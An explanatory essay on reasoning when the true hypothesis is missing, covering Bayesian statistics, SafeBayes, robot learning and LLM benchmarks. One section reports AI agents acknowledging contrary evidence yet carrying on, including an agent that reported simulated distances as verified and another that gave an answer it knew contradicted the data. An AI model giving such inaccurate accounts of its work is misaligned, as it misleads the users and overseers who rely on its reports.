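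Their version uses a different oracle, which answers questions about the agent's own forecasts, such as whether the agent thinks the next digit is 1 with probability above p. The forecasts are an average over programs that can also consult this oracle. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists and that the agents are included in their own list of hypotheses. However, the agents must all have the same prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before acting, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

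They also proved that an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead may never settle on the actions that are best by its own credences, even when the true hypothesis is among those it considers. Treating its own actions as evidence can also make an agent more stubborn, because it may believe both that changing its routine would cause a disaster and that making the change would be a sign that it lives in a universe where rewards are low.

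### What the oracle does for free

These results repair one failure of realisability. A Bayesian can have a true hypothesis about an opponent as capable as itself, and even about itself, without giving up coherence or conditionalisation. But someone has to supply the right list of hypotheses and the right oracle before the first move, so Ann never has to notice that her list is inadequate or think of a way to extend it.

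The opponent must also use the same oracle. Whichever reflective oracle Ann has, her list includes every opponent that an ordinary program could simulate, but it may leave out a Ben whose oracle gives different answers from hers. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify for human players, though they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture. Meulemans and colleagues call the result a form of "precomputed consistency" and would like to avoid it.

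The problem of limited computation remains, because the oracle supplies answers without anyone having to compute them. Someone wondering whether 8,051 is prime could write a program that tests it, ask the oracle what the program will output, and get the right answer without running it. No real program can replace the oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate it. At stage k, their procedure guesses answers to the first k questions. It tests the guesses by running the programs in those questions for k steps, and goes back to try others if it finds a contradiction. Its answers converge to those of a true reflective oracle, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given stage.

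Leike and colleagues describe their results as "purely theoretical", and no computer could run the agents that Meulemans and colleagues define. Meulemans and colleagues suggest a neural network trained on records of interacting agents as a practical counterpart. It would always produce a forecast without getting stuck in a loop, and it might do better by explicitly working through a few rounds of "she expects me to expect". Their ideal agent would gain nothing from this reasoning, because its forecasts already take everything into account and the reasoning adds no new observations. The network's forecasts would be less complete, and it would probably also lack a true hypothesis about its opponents. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of their theory's benefit such a network would have.

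## Regression with a wrong model: testing and discounting one's own assumptions

Nobody gives statisticians the right list of hypotheses, and in many fields they expect every model they use to be false. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, say that in social science a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any model now in use. Jewson (2026), in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model generally does not. Statisticians can test the model and replace it, or they can keep it and change how they use it to learn from data.

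### Comparing a model with its own simulations

A posterior predictive check uses a fitted model to simulate data and compares the simulations with the real data. Suppose a forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown probability of rain, whatever the weather was the day before. She starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. She then sees 6 dry days, 5 wet days, 6 dry days and 3 wet days. The check has five steps:

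1. She conditionalises on the 20 days. Her credences about the probability of rain now follow the distribution Beta(9, 13), which has an average of 0.41.
2. She chooses a feature of the data that would matter if the model were wrong. She suspects that wet days come in spells, so she counts how often the weather changed between wet and dry, which is 3 times.
3. She draws a probability of rain at random from her new credences and simulates 20 days with it.
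4. She repeats this thousands of times and counts the changes in each simulation.
5. She compares the results with the real weather. The simulations have 8.8 changes on average, and only 1.6% of them have 3 or fewer.

The real weather would therefore be surprising if her model were right. The 1.6% is not the probability that the model is true, and checking a different feature could have led her to a different conclusion. If she had counted wet days, she would have found nothing wrong, because the simulations average 8.2 wet days and the real data contain 8.

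She can now let the probability of rain depend on the previous day's weather. Of the seven wet days for which she also saw the next day's weather, six were followed by rain, so her forecast of rain for tomorrow rises from 0.41 to 0.78.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs to percentages, because a graph can also show what is wrong with a model. They describe a study of American elections that began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others, but income had the same effect on votes everywhere. When the researchers plotted the survey responses against the fitted curves, the two did not match. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. In a study of redistricting, a graph changed the main conclusion by showing that the largest effect was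 to reduce partisan bias rather than to help either party.

### Is a check a kind of Bayesian updating?

Gelman and Shalizi argue that such checks are indispensable and are not Bayesian updating. They distinguish the statistician from an imaginary Bayesian agent, which is certain that one of its hypotheses is the exact truth and learns only by conditionalising. The statistician uses the agent's calculations but does not share its certainty. Under every hypothesis on the forecaster's original list, one day's weather has no effect on the next. If she only conditionalised, she could see a thousand days of long wet and dry spells and still be certain that the spells were a coincidence.

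Conditionalisation also only compares hypotheses with each other, whereas a check compares one model with the data. Gelman and Shalizi think checking is closer to how science works. At the start of the twentieth century, physicists knew from Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies that something in Newtonian physics had to change, although nobody yet had a replacement.

Many Bayesians disagree. Gelman and Shalizi quote a textbook by the statistician Mark Schervish, which advises anyone willing to consider other models to add them to the list and calculate their probabilities. On this view, a check is at best a rough substitute for comparing the model with a wider class of models. The forecaster's case fits this view well. She could have started with a credence of 0.1 in a model where the probability of rain depends on the day before, treating all values of its two probabilities as equally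 plausible. The 20 days are about 28 times as probable under that model as under her original one, so conditionalisation would have raised her credence in the new model to 0.75.

Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list all the models that might be right, or could work with the list if they had it. They also distrust the probabilities that come from comparing models. If a model has a parameter that could lie between −100 and 100, widening the range to −1,000 to 1,000 will hardly change the estimate of the parameter, but it can divide the odds on the model by ten. They would rather build a larger model that includes the rivals as special cases, and check that larger model.

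Bayesians are right that checking a model involves alternatives to it. The forecaster counted changes in the weather because she already suspected that it came in spells. But she needed only that suspicion, not a second model with its own prior, and a graph can reveal a pattern that nobody suspected. She also could not have abandoned her first model by conditionalising, because she had given it a credence of 1.

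Some statisticians think posterior predictive checks miss too many bad models because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. Every model also fails with enough data, so someone has to decide which failures matter. Gelman and Shalizi advise looking for errors that would undermine the conclusions one wants to draw, which is sensible but is not a rule a machine could follow. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is underdeveloped.

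### When easy data do harm

A statistician may use a wrong model because no better one is available, or because the model is needed for only one purpose. Spam filters, for example, often work well with models that are obviously wrong about language. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014; revised journal version, 2017) shows that Bayesian reasoning can fail even when a wrong model contains the right answer to the question.

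The example is regression, which estimates how an outcome y depends on one or more inputs x. In the simplest version, a fair coin decides how to generate each data point. If it lands heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around 0. If it lands tails, x and y are both 0. The best curve for predicting y is therefore the flat line y = 0. The reasoner considers this line along with polynomials of degree up to 50, and assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. This is false because about half the points have no noise. But those points lie exactly on the right line, so they seem like they should help the reasoner find it.

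In fact, the points set to zero cause the failure. After 100 points, the Bayesian estimate is a curve that bends to follow the noise. The main experiment used 50 inputs, of which only the first four affected y, and again set half the points to zero. Over 30 runs, the average squared error of the Bayesian predictions was about three times the lowest achievable until the reasoner had seen about 100 points. The reasoner also favoured models with too many inputs and overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs, though they have not proved this. When the noise was equally large everywhere, Bayesian reasoning did very well with either 50 or 100 inputs.

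They trace the failure to averaging. A Bayesian forecast is an average over many curves, weighted by credence. In the polynomial example, the average forecast at x = 0 is that y will be very close to 0, with much less noise than the best single hypothesis allows, so it gets a very good logarithmic score on half the points. Elsewhere it does worse than the flat line, but it loses less there than it gains at x = 0. The average therefore scores better than any single hypothesis on the list, even though the curves in it are poor.

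Grünwald and van Ommen call this **hypercompression**, because a better logarithmic score means the forecasts could compress the data into fewer bits. In one run of the main experiment, after about 90 points, the average had beaten the best single hypothesis by a margin that would have a probability below e⁻³⁰, less than one in ten trillion, if the model and prior were right. The Bayesian guarantee about logarithmic scores still held, but it does not cover squared error, which is what matters to someone looking for the right curve.

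### Raising the likelihood to a power

Their repair, SafeBayes, makes the reasoner learn more slowly. It replaces conditionalisation with the rule

new Cr(θ) ∝ old Cr(θ) × p(data given θ)^η

where θ is a hypothesis, ∝ means "is proportional to", and η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 1, this is ordinary conditionalisation. If η is 0, the data have no effect. If η is 1/2, 100 data points count for as much as 50 did before.

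Several people had proposed this rule earlier, but the best value of η depends on the unknown truth. SafeBayes chooses it by testing how well each value would have predicted the data:

1. List some candidate values. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 of them, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each point, work out the credences that the rule gives on the basis of the earlier points.
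3. Calculate the logarithmic loss of each hypothesis on the new point, and average these losses using the credences as weights.
4. Add up the averages over all the points, and choose the η with the smallest total. If there is a tie, choose the largest.

The third step differs from the ordinary Bayesian approach, which would average the forecasts first and then calculate the loss:

Bayesian loss = −log (average of p(y given θ))

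SafeBayes loss = average of (−log p(y given θ))

The second is never smaller than the first, and it stays high even when bad hypotheses mix into a good forecast. This change is essential, because when Grünwald and van Ommen chose η by the Bayesian loss, they got values close to 1 and no improvement. A reasoner that judged its own method by its usual standard would therefore have approved of the failing method.

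On most runs of the main experiment, SafeBayes chose an η close to 0.4. It needed about twice as many points as with a correct model, the best one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the main experiment. In a variant that always used all 50 inputs, it did better even with a correct model, because the prior had led the reasoner to expect much larger effects than there were. Standard methods of model selection, including several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with the half-zero data.

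Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say they do not know how often real data behave like this. The effect was weaker when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero. An earlier theorem by Grünwald guarantees that a version of SafeBayes finds the best hypothesis on the list, but the theorem assumes a limit on how much the hypotheses can disagree about any observation, and this regression violates that assumption. The *Supplementary material* to the 2017 version confirms that SafeBayes cannot handle some problems with wrong models.

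### The same power applied to a coin

The coin watcher, which considers only biases of 1/3 and 2/3, illustrates the effect and limits of raising the likelihood to a power η. Its odds on the 2/3 hypothesis become 2^(η × (heads − tails)) to 1. If heads lead by ten and η is 0.4, its credence is 0.94 instead of 0.999. The table gives the chance that, after a given number of flips of a fair coin, the reasoner is more than 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses.

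| η | After 100 flips | After 10,000 flips | After 1,000,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.1 | almost 0% | 50% | 95% |

Any fixed power only delays the swings. If η fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of flips, the credence would stay between 1/3 and 2/3 about two-thirds of the time, but it would keep moving. It would settle at 1/2 only if η fell faster than that.

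SafeBayes does not favor such small values of η here. The two hypotheses predict a fair coin equally badly, so all values of η have the same expected total loss, and which one SafeBayes selects depends on chance. Staying at 50/50 would predict better, but the SafeBayes loss ignores the benefits of mixing.

Grünwald and van Ommen find a warning sign in a similar example, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. They add up the difference between the SafeBayes loss and the Bayesian loss at each flip. A reasoner that trusted its model would expect this total to grow very slowly, but with a fair coin it grows roughly as √n. The total can therefore reveal a problem with the model, even though SafeBayes cannot correct it.

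Jewson describes other ways of choosing the power, such as adjusting it until intervals that should contain the right value 95% of the time do so in repeated samples. But a regression has many parameters, and a wrong model can make the reasoner too confident about one and too cautious about another. A single power widens or narrows all the intervals together, so it generally cannot correct them all.

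### Scoring the average forecast

A newer method does reward mixing. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the fact that conditionalisation is equivalent to a problem of finding the best compromise. Among all ways of spreading credence over the hypotheses, it selects the one that minimises

average over θ of (−log p(data given θ)) + distance from the prior

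where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. As data accumulate, the first term dominates, and the reasoner usually becomes certain of whichever hypothesis fits best. McLatchie and colleagues instead minimise

sum over data points of (−log (average over θ of p(point given θ))) + distance from the prior

They call the resulting distribution a **predictively oriented posterior**. Their method puts the average inside the logarithm, whereas SafeBayes takes it outside, because SafeBayes is designed to find the best single hypothesis and theirs is designed to find the combination of hypotheses that gives the best forecasts.

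The new method solves the coin watcher's problem. If 60 of the first 100 flips are heads, the best forecast is a 0.6 chance of heads, which the reasoner gets by giving the 2/3 hypothesis a weight of 0.8. The method also penalises distance from the prior, which pulls this weight back a little towards 1/2. With more flips of a fair coin, the weight settles at 1/2 and the swings stop. After the same 100 flips, ordinary conditionalisation would make the reasoner about a million to one sure of the 2/3 hypothesis.

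McLatchie and colleagues prove three results for large numbers of independent observations, under some technical conditions:

- If one of the hypotheses is true, the method predicts almost as well as ordinary Bayesian reasoning.
- If some mixture of hypotheses would predict better than any one of them, the method beats ordinary Bayesian reasoning and approaches the best possible mixture.
- If some mixture matches the truth exactly, the forecasts converge to the truth, and the method's 90% prediction intervals come to contain about 90% of new observations.

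The new method is not guaranteed to be calibrated if no mixture of its hypotheses matches the data. If the coin watcher's hypotheses were 0.4 and 0.42, no mixture would reach 0.5, and the method would end up with all its weight on 0.42. Even with two hypotheses that can be mixed to reach 0.5, it would forecast 1/2 forever for the repeating sequence 101010..., since neither hypothesis allows one flip to affect the next.

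The method also changes what a credence means. A weight of 0.5 on the 2/3 hypothesis is now closer to the share of the data that the hypothesis describes best than to the probability that it is true. To update its weights, the reasoner generally has to go back to the earlier data, whereas a Bayesian can update the old weights using only the newest observation.

The largest test used about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, and the task was to predict each object's redshift, which astronomers use to estimate distance, from its brightness at different wavelengths. A few objects had much higher redshifts than the model could easily accommodate. Ordinary Bayesian prediction intervals meant to cover more than 90% of the objects were too narrow, while the new method's intervals came much closer to the intended coverage.

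The method's results in smaller tests need interpretation. For 5,988 putts by professional golfers, it split its weight between two different effects of distance on success. McLatchie and colleagues suggest that there may be two groups of golfers, but a curve of the wrong shape could also produce a split. For house prices in 506 districts of Boston, the method found a second, smaller group of expensive districts, which appears partly because the records list every price above $50,000 as $50,000.

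In 2025 the main practical obstacle was computation. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) approximates the method by fitting m copies of the model's parameters at once and scoring their average forecast. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. On crime records from 85 regions of France in the 1830s, 16 copies were enough to predict significantly better than ordinary Bayes, and took about as long to run. With 256 copies, a standard algorithm took about four hours and a new one about two minutes. The theory does not yet cover models with inputs such as literacy or wealth, which the French example used, and there is no established rule for choosing m.

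The 2026 paper also tests models known to be simplifications. In a model of neutrons scattering off calcium nuclei, the ordinary Bayesian 68% interval contained only half of the measurements, and the new method gave a more realistic spread. In a simulated epidemic, the infection rate fell from 0.25 to 0.2 partway through, as it might after a lockdown, but the model assumed a constant rate. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning concentrated its weight on a single rate for the whole epidemic. The new method spread its weight over several rates, so its forecasts were less overconfident, but it could not represent a rate that changed on a particular day. A statistician who plotted the model's errors against time might spot the change and add it to the model.

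## A robot and an automated critic that test their own models

A statistician who adds a lockdown to her model of an epidemic has noticed that the old model fits badly, worked out what it is missing, and invented one that fits better. Researchers have built machines that can do some of these steps, but the researchers often do the rest themselves.

### A robot that learns less from what it cannot explain

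Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, described a robot arm that can detect when its model doesn't capture what a person wants. The arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. A person can teach it by guiding it along a path or by pushing it while it moves. The robot assumes that the person cares about some mixture of three features: how efficiently the arm moves, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far it stays from the laptop. Each hypothesis, θ, is a set of weights for these features that assigns every path a cost. If the person wants to keep the coffee away from her clothes, every hypothesis is false because none includes that feature.

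Earlier robots could be unsure which hypothesis was right, but they took it for granted that one of them was. Bobu and colleagues let the robot also estimate how well any hypothesis explains the person's movements:

P(path given θ, β) ∝ e^(−β × cost of the path under θ)

If β is 0, every path is equally probable, whatever she wants. The higher β is, the more strongly the robot expects her to choose the path that best fits what she wants. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance, but this robot has joint credences about θ and β, and conditionalises on each demonstration. The weights must have a fixed overall size, because doubling them all would have the same effect as doubling β.

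Suppose there are only three paths and two hypotheses, each with a credence of 1/2.

| Path | Cost if she cares about the table | Cost if she cares about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 0 | 1 |
| Wide of the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Away from her body | 1 | 0.5 |

She guides the arm away from her body. A robot that fixes β at 3 becomes 79% sure that she cares about the laptop, because that hypothesis explains the path slightly less badly. If she repeats the demonstration, it becomes 94% sure. A second robot starts out giving equal credence to β being 3 and β being 0. After two demonstrations, it is 87% sure that β is 0, and its credence in the laptop hypothesis is only 56%. But the second robot is also slower to learn from a demonstration that one of its hypotheses explains well. If she had guided the arm low over the table once, the first robot would have been 96% sure that she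 cared about the table, and the second only 77%.

A β of 0 makes every path equally probable, so it works like a catch-all hypothesis with a definite likelihood. The robot gets this likelihood by assuming that movements it cannot explain are random. Bobu and colleagues accept that the robot therefore cannot tell whether its list of features is incomplete or its formula for human behaviour is wrong.

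They tested the method on demonstrations from 12 people, using 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When they asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, the robot correctly spread its credence over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

Two other tests went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. As a result, the right feature was on the robot's list but seemed to explain a single demonstration badly, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to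 recognise it.

### Learning from a push

The robot has to respond to a push almost immediately, so it estimates β with a shortcut. It works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on a feature it knows about, and compares that with the actual push:

β = k / (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is a constant. Pushing the arm straight down efficiently brings the cup closer to the table, so it gives a high β. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup gives a low β, which suggests that the person wanted something else.

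To teach the robot what counts as a low β, the researchers asked 12 more people to correct particular features and labelled each push by whether the feature was on the robot's list. The estimates of β were significantly higher for features on the list (p = 0.0017). The robot uses these labelled examples to estimate the probability that its features explain a new push, and multiplies its usual change in the weights by that probability. The standard method, used as the baseline, always makes the full change.

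Another 12 people tried both methods on four tasks. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at a tilt in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting. On the two tasks where it was missing, the new method kept the features of the robot's path significantly closer to what the researchers had specified (p = 0.001). The two methods did about equally well when the robot had the feature.

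The participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method (p = 0.0046). But their reports of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle can avoid drawing false conclusions about the cup's height, but it still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

It is also harder for the robot to notice that none of its hypotheses is right when it has more of them. Bobu and colleagues point out that a richer set of hypotheses may always contain one that explains a single demonstration fairly well. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations to find out that no hypothesis explains them all.

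### Asking a person what is missing

In a later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot responds to a low β by asking the person to teach it a new feature. It relies on her to identify which feature is missing. She then guides the arm through a series of movements, starting where the feature is strongly present, and the robot learns from them how to measure it.

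*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared this approach with a new method that learns preferences without preset features. In tests with a real robot and a simulated person, the earlier approach required the person to give ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature, but the new method still did better whenever a feature was missing.

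Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, gave the robot some ability to diagnose its own model. If a person cares about a feature and demonstrates it well, its value should vary little between demonstrations. The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely, names them in ordinary language, and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, this recovered people's preferences significantly better than asking at random or passively collecting demonstrations. But the robot can only name features it already has, so it could not have reported that it lacked a feature for the distance to the person's body.

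*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this kind of detection and also assumes a list of candidate features, though a language model could supply the list from a description of the task. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), users say which features matter, and the robot learns the weights from their demonstrations. In all of this work, the robot gets the idea it lacks from an outside source.

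### A critic that writes its own tests

Language models know about a far wider range of things that might matter, but they also invent problems that don't exist. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, therefore had a language model propose tests of a statistical model and left the verdict to ordinary code. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a description of the dataset and the code of the statistical model. It does not see the data or the model's predictions.
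2. It writes a number of short programs, usually 24, that each measure something the model might get wrong. One measures how much more radon levels vary in basements than on first floors.
3. Ordinary code uses each program for a posterior predictive check, and counts how often the simulated value is at least as large as the real one.
4. The code adjusts for the number of tests and discards any result that chance could easily explain.
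5. A language model describes the remaining problems in words.

The adjustment matters because, with 24 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would reject a correct model 71% of the time. The adjustment lowers the threshold for each test to about 0.2%.

To measure false alarms, Li and colleagues generated data from known models. They paired some datasets with the right model and others with one that missed a feature of the data, such as a bell curve for data with many extreme values. The share of correct models that the critic rejected stayed close to whatever threshold they chose. At every rate of false alarms, the critic caught more wrong models than a standard check of the mean and variance. For the data with extreme values, GPT-4 Turbo had proposed measuring kurtosis, which shows how heavy the tails of a distribution are.

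The low rate of false alarms is due mainly to the code. The language model contributes by choosing the right faults to test for, which is a form of diagnosis. In one experiment, radon levels depended on uranium in the soil and on the floor where they were measured, but the statistical model left out the floor. The dataset also listed the county and soil type, which had no effect. Of 20 criticisms, five passed the significance test, and four of those correctly identified the floor. The fifth was only that the range of values was wrong. When a language model looked for faults without these tests, its criticisms often led to revisions that added every available column, relevant or not. However, the missing feature that the successful critic identified was already a column in the dataset.

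Li and colleagues then applied the critic to real datasets with models written by experts, and had another language model revise the models in response. The best revision beat the expert's model by more than two standard errors on 82% of the datasets. Many of these improvements may not have needed tests, since CriticAL beat a critic that read the model's code but ran no tests by that margin on 53% of the datasets and lost to it on 29%. CriticAL's ignorance of the data also sometimes hurt it. For example, it dealt poorly with a model that could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative. In other cases it found a real fault, but the revising model made a mistake in the new code.

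Later systems kept the separation between criticism and revision. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) uses CriticAL's method in an automated psychology laboratory and tells the critic not to propose a new model. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses calibration to detect and repair faulty statistical programs written by language models, because a program can run without errors and still be a bad model.

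### Ten experiments and a fixed idea

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could also collect the data they needed. It includes ten simulated environments, such as a growing population of falcons and people choosing between small immediate rewards and larger delayed ones. An agent chooses up to ten experiments, sees the results, and makes predictions. The benchmark compares the expected information from each experiment with that from the best of 100 random ones. The agent must also explain its findings to a second language model, which makes predictions without doing any experiments.

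The results were poor. Errors were scaled so that 0 matches always guessing the average, and lower is better. After ten experiments, GPT-4o's error fell from 1.95 to −0.57 for the falcons but rose from 0.32 to 0.87 for the delayed rewards. The models often did better when nobody told them what they were studying. When told the subject, they sometimes made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded symmetrically around the centre of a map, and did not revise it when the evidence went against it. Letting GPT-4o write and fit its own statistical models did not reliably help, because it tended to choose forms that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

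### Finding a better formula

Newer systems do much better on such problems by giving language models a narrower job. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses GPT-5.6 Luna only to propose hypotheses. Ordinary code fits them, weighs them, chooses experiments, and checks the best hypothesis against new results. Murphy programmed it to prompt the language model for more hypotheses if the error is too large. In one simulated enzyme reaction, bad fits after 6 and 15 observations each triggered a new prompt, and the second led to a formula that sharply reduced the error.

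Murphy also supplied some of the ideas, since the agent began with nine standard mechanisms for enzyme reactions. The agent doesn't always find the right formula. In one reaction, the rate followed a simple power of the concentration, but after 15 observations the agent preferred a formula in which the rate levels off. Its error was more than twice the permitted amount, while a rival system passed.

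*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of invention. Its system asks Claude Opus 5.5 for new formulas after every experiment, so it does not need to notice that the old ones are inadequate. On three of their four benchmarks, the researchers hid the variable names and the subject of the experiment. In one run, none of the starting formulas was right, but after nine observations Claude proposed the correct one, 1 − e^(−kx), which soon ranked first. One of these benchmarks, NewtonBench, uses altered laws of physics, and the system often found the exact formula there. These are short formulas in simulated worlds, and Claude already knew the mathematical functions in them, but it still added the right hypothesis to a list that had lacked it.

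Yuh and colleagues also tested whether Claude could judge the hypotheses itself. They gave it 20 observations and 12 formulas, one of which was correct. For comparison, a program calculated the probability of the data under each formula, averaged over the formula's possible parameter values, and chose the formula with the highest average. The table shows how often Claude and the program chose the correct formula.

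| Benchmark | Claude | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| ChemBench (enzyme reactions) | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| BoxingGym | 18.5% | 63.0% |
| ForceBench (forces and motion) | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| NewtonBench (altered physical laws) | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| All runs | 79.3% | 84.8% |

The calculation was better overall and much better on BoxingGym, but Claude was better on NewtonBench. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that comparing only the listed formulas, as the calculation does, can hide the need for a new one. Yuh and colleagues reduce this risk by showing Claude both how probable each formula is and where its predictions go wrong. Their system predicted worst when Claude received neither.

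Adding a formula partway through is not conditionalisation, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) acknowledges the same about a similar step in a guessing game. A system can also improve its model without diagnosing what is wrong with it. In *AutoStan* (2026), a coding agent edits a Bayesian model and decides whether to keep each change by how well the model predicts unseen data. When the data contained outliers, the agent first tried a heavier-tailed distribution and eventually wrote a model in which some of the data come from a separate, contaminated source.

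### Noticing a problem and carrying on

In Murphy's system, the code requests new hypotheses when the fit is bad, but agents that manage their own work often notice a problem and do nothing about it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that 68 of them (72%) contained evidence against the mistake before its effects showed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the places as verified. Agents that did respond typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

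The same thing happens in scientific work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a molecule. Its proposed structure implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measurement showed three. The agent noted the discrepancy and gave the structure as its final answer anyway. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the evidence for the correct answers to a set of biology questions. Claude agents noticed that the evidence was missing, but still gave enough of the original answers to earn 77% of the credit. They also often kept their answers when the researchers reversed the evidence.

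Most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict, so they showed no sign of the distrust a scientist might reasonably have for data that contradict well-established biology. An agent that revised its theory after every surprise would also do badly, since some surprises come from faulty data. *Triage-PiEvo* (2026) therefore adds a step between detecting an anomaly and changing the theory. It weighs the harm of a false revision against the harm of missing a real mechanism, and relies on a revised principle only after it has passed independent tests on new cases.

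## Language models and questions whose right answer is missing

An agent that runs a whole investigation can go wrong in many places. A simpler experiment isolates one of them. Researchers take a multiple-choice question, remove the right answer, and see whether a language model rejects the remaining options or picks one anyway.

This resembles the case of the doctor who had not thought of malaria, but the model has a big advantage because an examiner wrote its list of options. A model that knows about malaria can make the diagnosis first and then see that it is not on the list. Many of the tests also offer "none of the other answers", a catch-all hypothesis that the model did not have to think of itself. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model could find a gap in its own ideas. Failing is a worse sign, because the model may have known the missing answer.

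### A medical exam without the right answers

Suhana Bedi and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". In one question, about a newborn whose foot turns inward, the original answer was "Reassurance" because the condition usually corrects itself. A clinician checked whether the new option was the only correct one, and 68 questions passed. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* gives the fall in accuracy for each model.

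| Model (2025 test) | Fall in accuracy, in points | Net loss out of 68 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2 | 26 |

Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, gives somewhat different figures for GPT-4o and Claude. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained in extended reasoning, lost the least, but they differ from the other four in many other ways, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Both Dolan and PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* report that the researchers asked all six models to reason step by step. This did not prevent the losses, and we can't tell whether it reduced them without results for the same models answering directly.

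All six models are now out of date. In July 2026, Afrasyab ran a similar test on 100 MedQA questions (*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, 2026). Accuracy fell by 10 points for Claude Opus 4.8 (from 92% to 82%), 7 for Grok 4.3, 6 for GPT-5.5 and 2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. This is a large improvement on 2025, although the instructions made the test easier by mentioning that the right answer might not be listed.

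Griot and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of their own knowledge, that medicine requires. Their benchmark, MetaMedQA, includes questions with the right option missing and questions that nobody can answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) compared a small older model, GPT-4.1-nano, with GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's 1,373 questions. GPT-4.1-nano identified 19% of the questions with the right option missing and 26% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5.5 identified 68% and 56%.

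The models also had to state their confidence and say whether they needed more information. GPT-5.5 was right 85% of the time and 91% confident on average, and it was still highly confident when it was wrong. Both models had to state their confidence, so the results don't show whether doing so made them more careful. When the right answer was missing, GPT-5.5 failed to notice 32% of the time here but only 12% of the time in Afrasyab's test. The warning in Afrasyab's instructions may explain part of the difference.

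### Reasons for choosing a wrong answer

Bedi and colleagues think the models were matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning about the patients. MedQA is public, so a model may have memorised that "Reassurance" goes with this newborn. Or it may never have known the answer and had picked "Reassurance" by ruling out worse options. It would then have no reason to reject the whole list when "Reassurance" disappeared.

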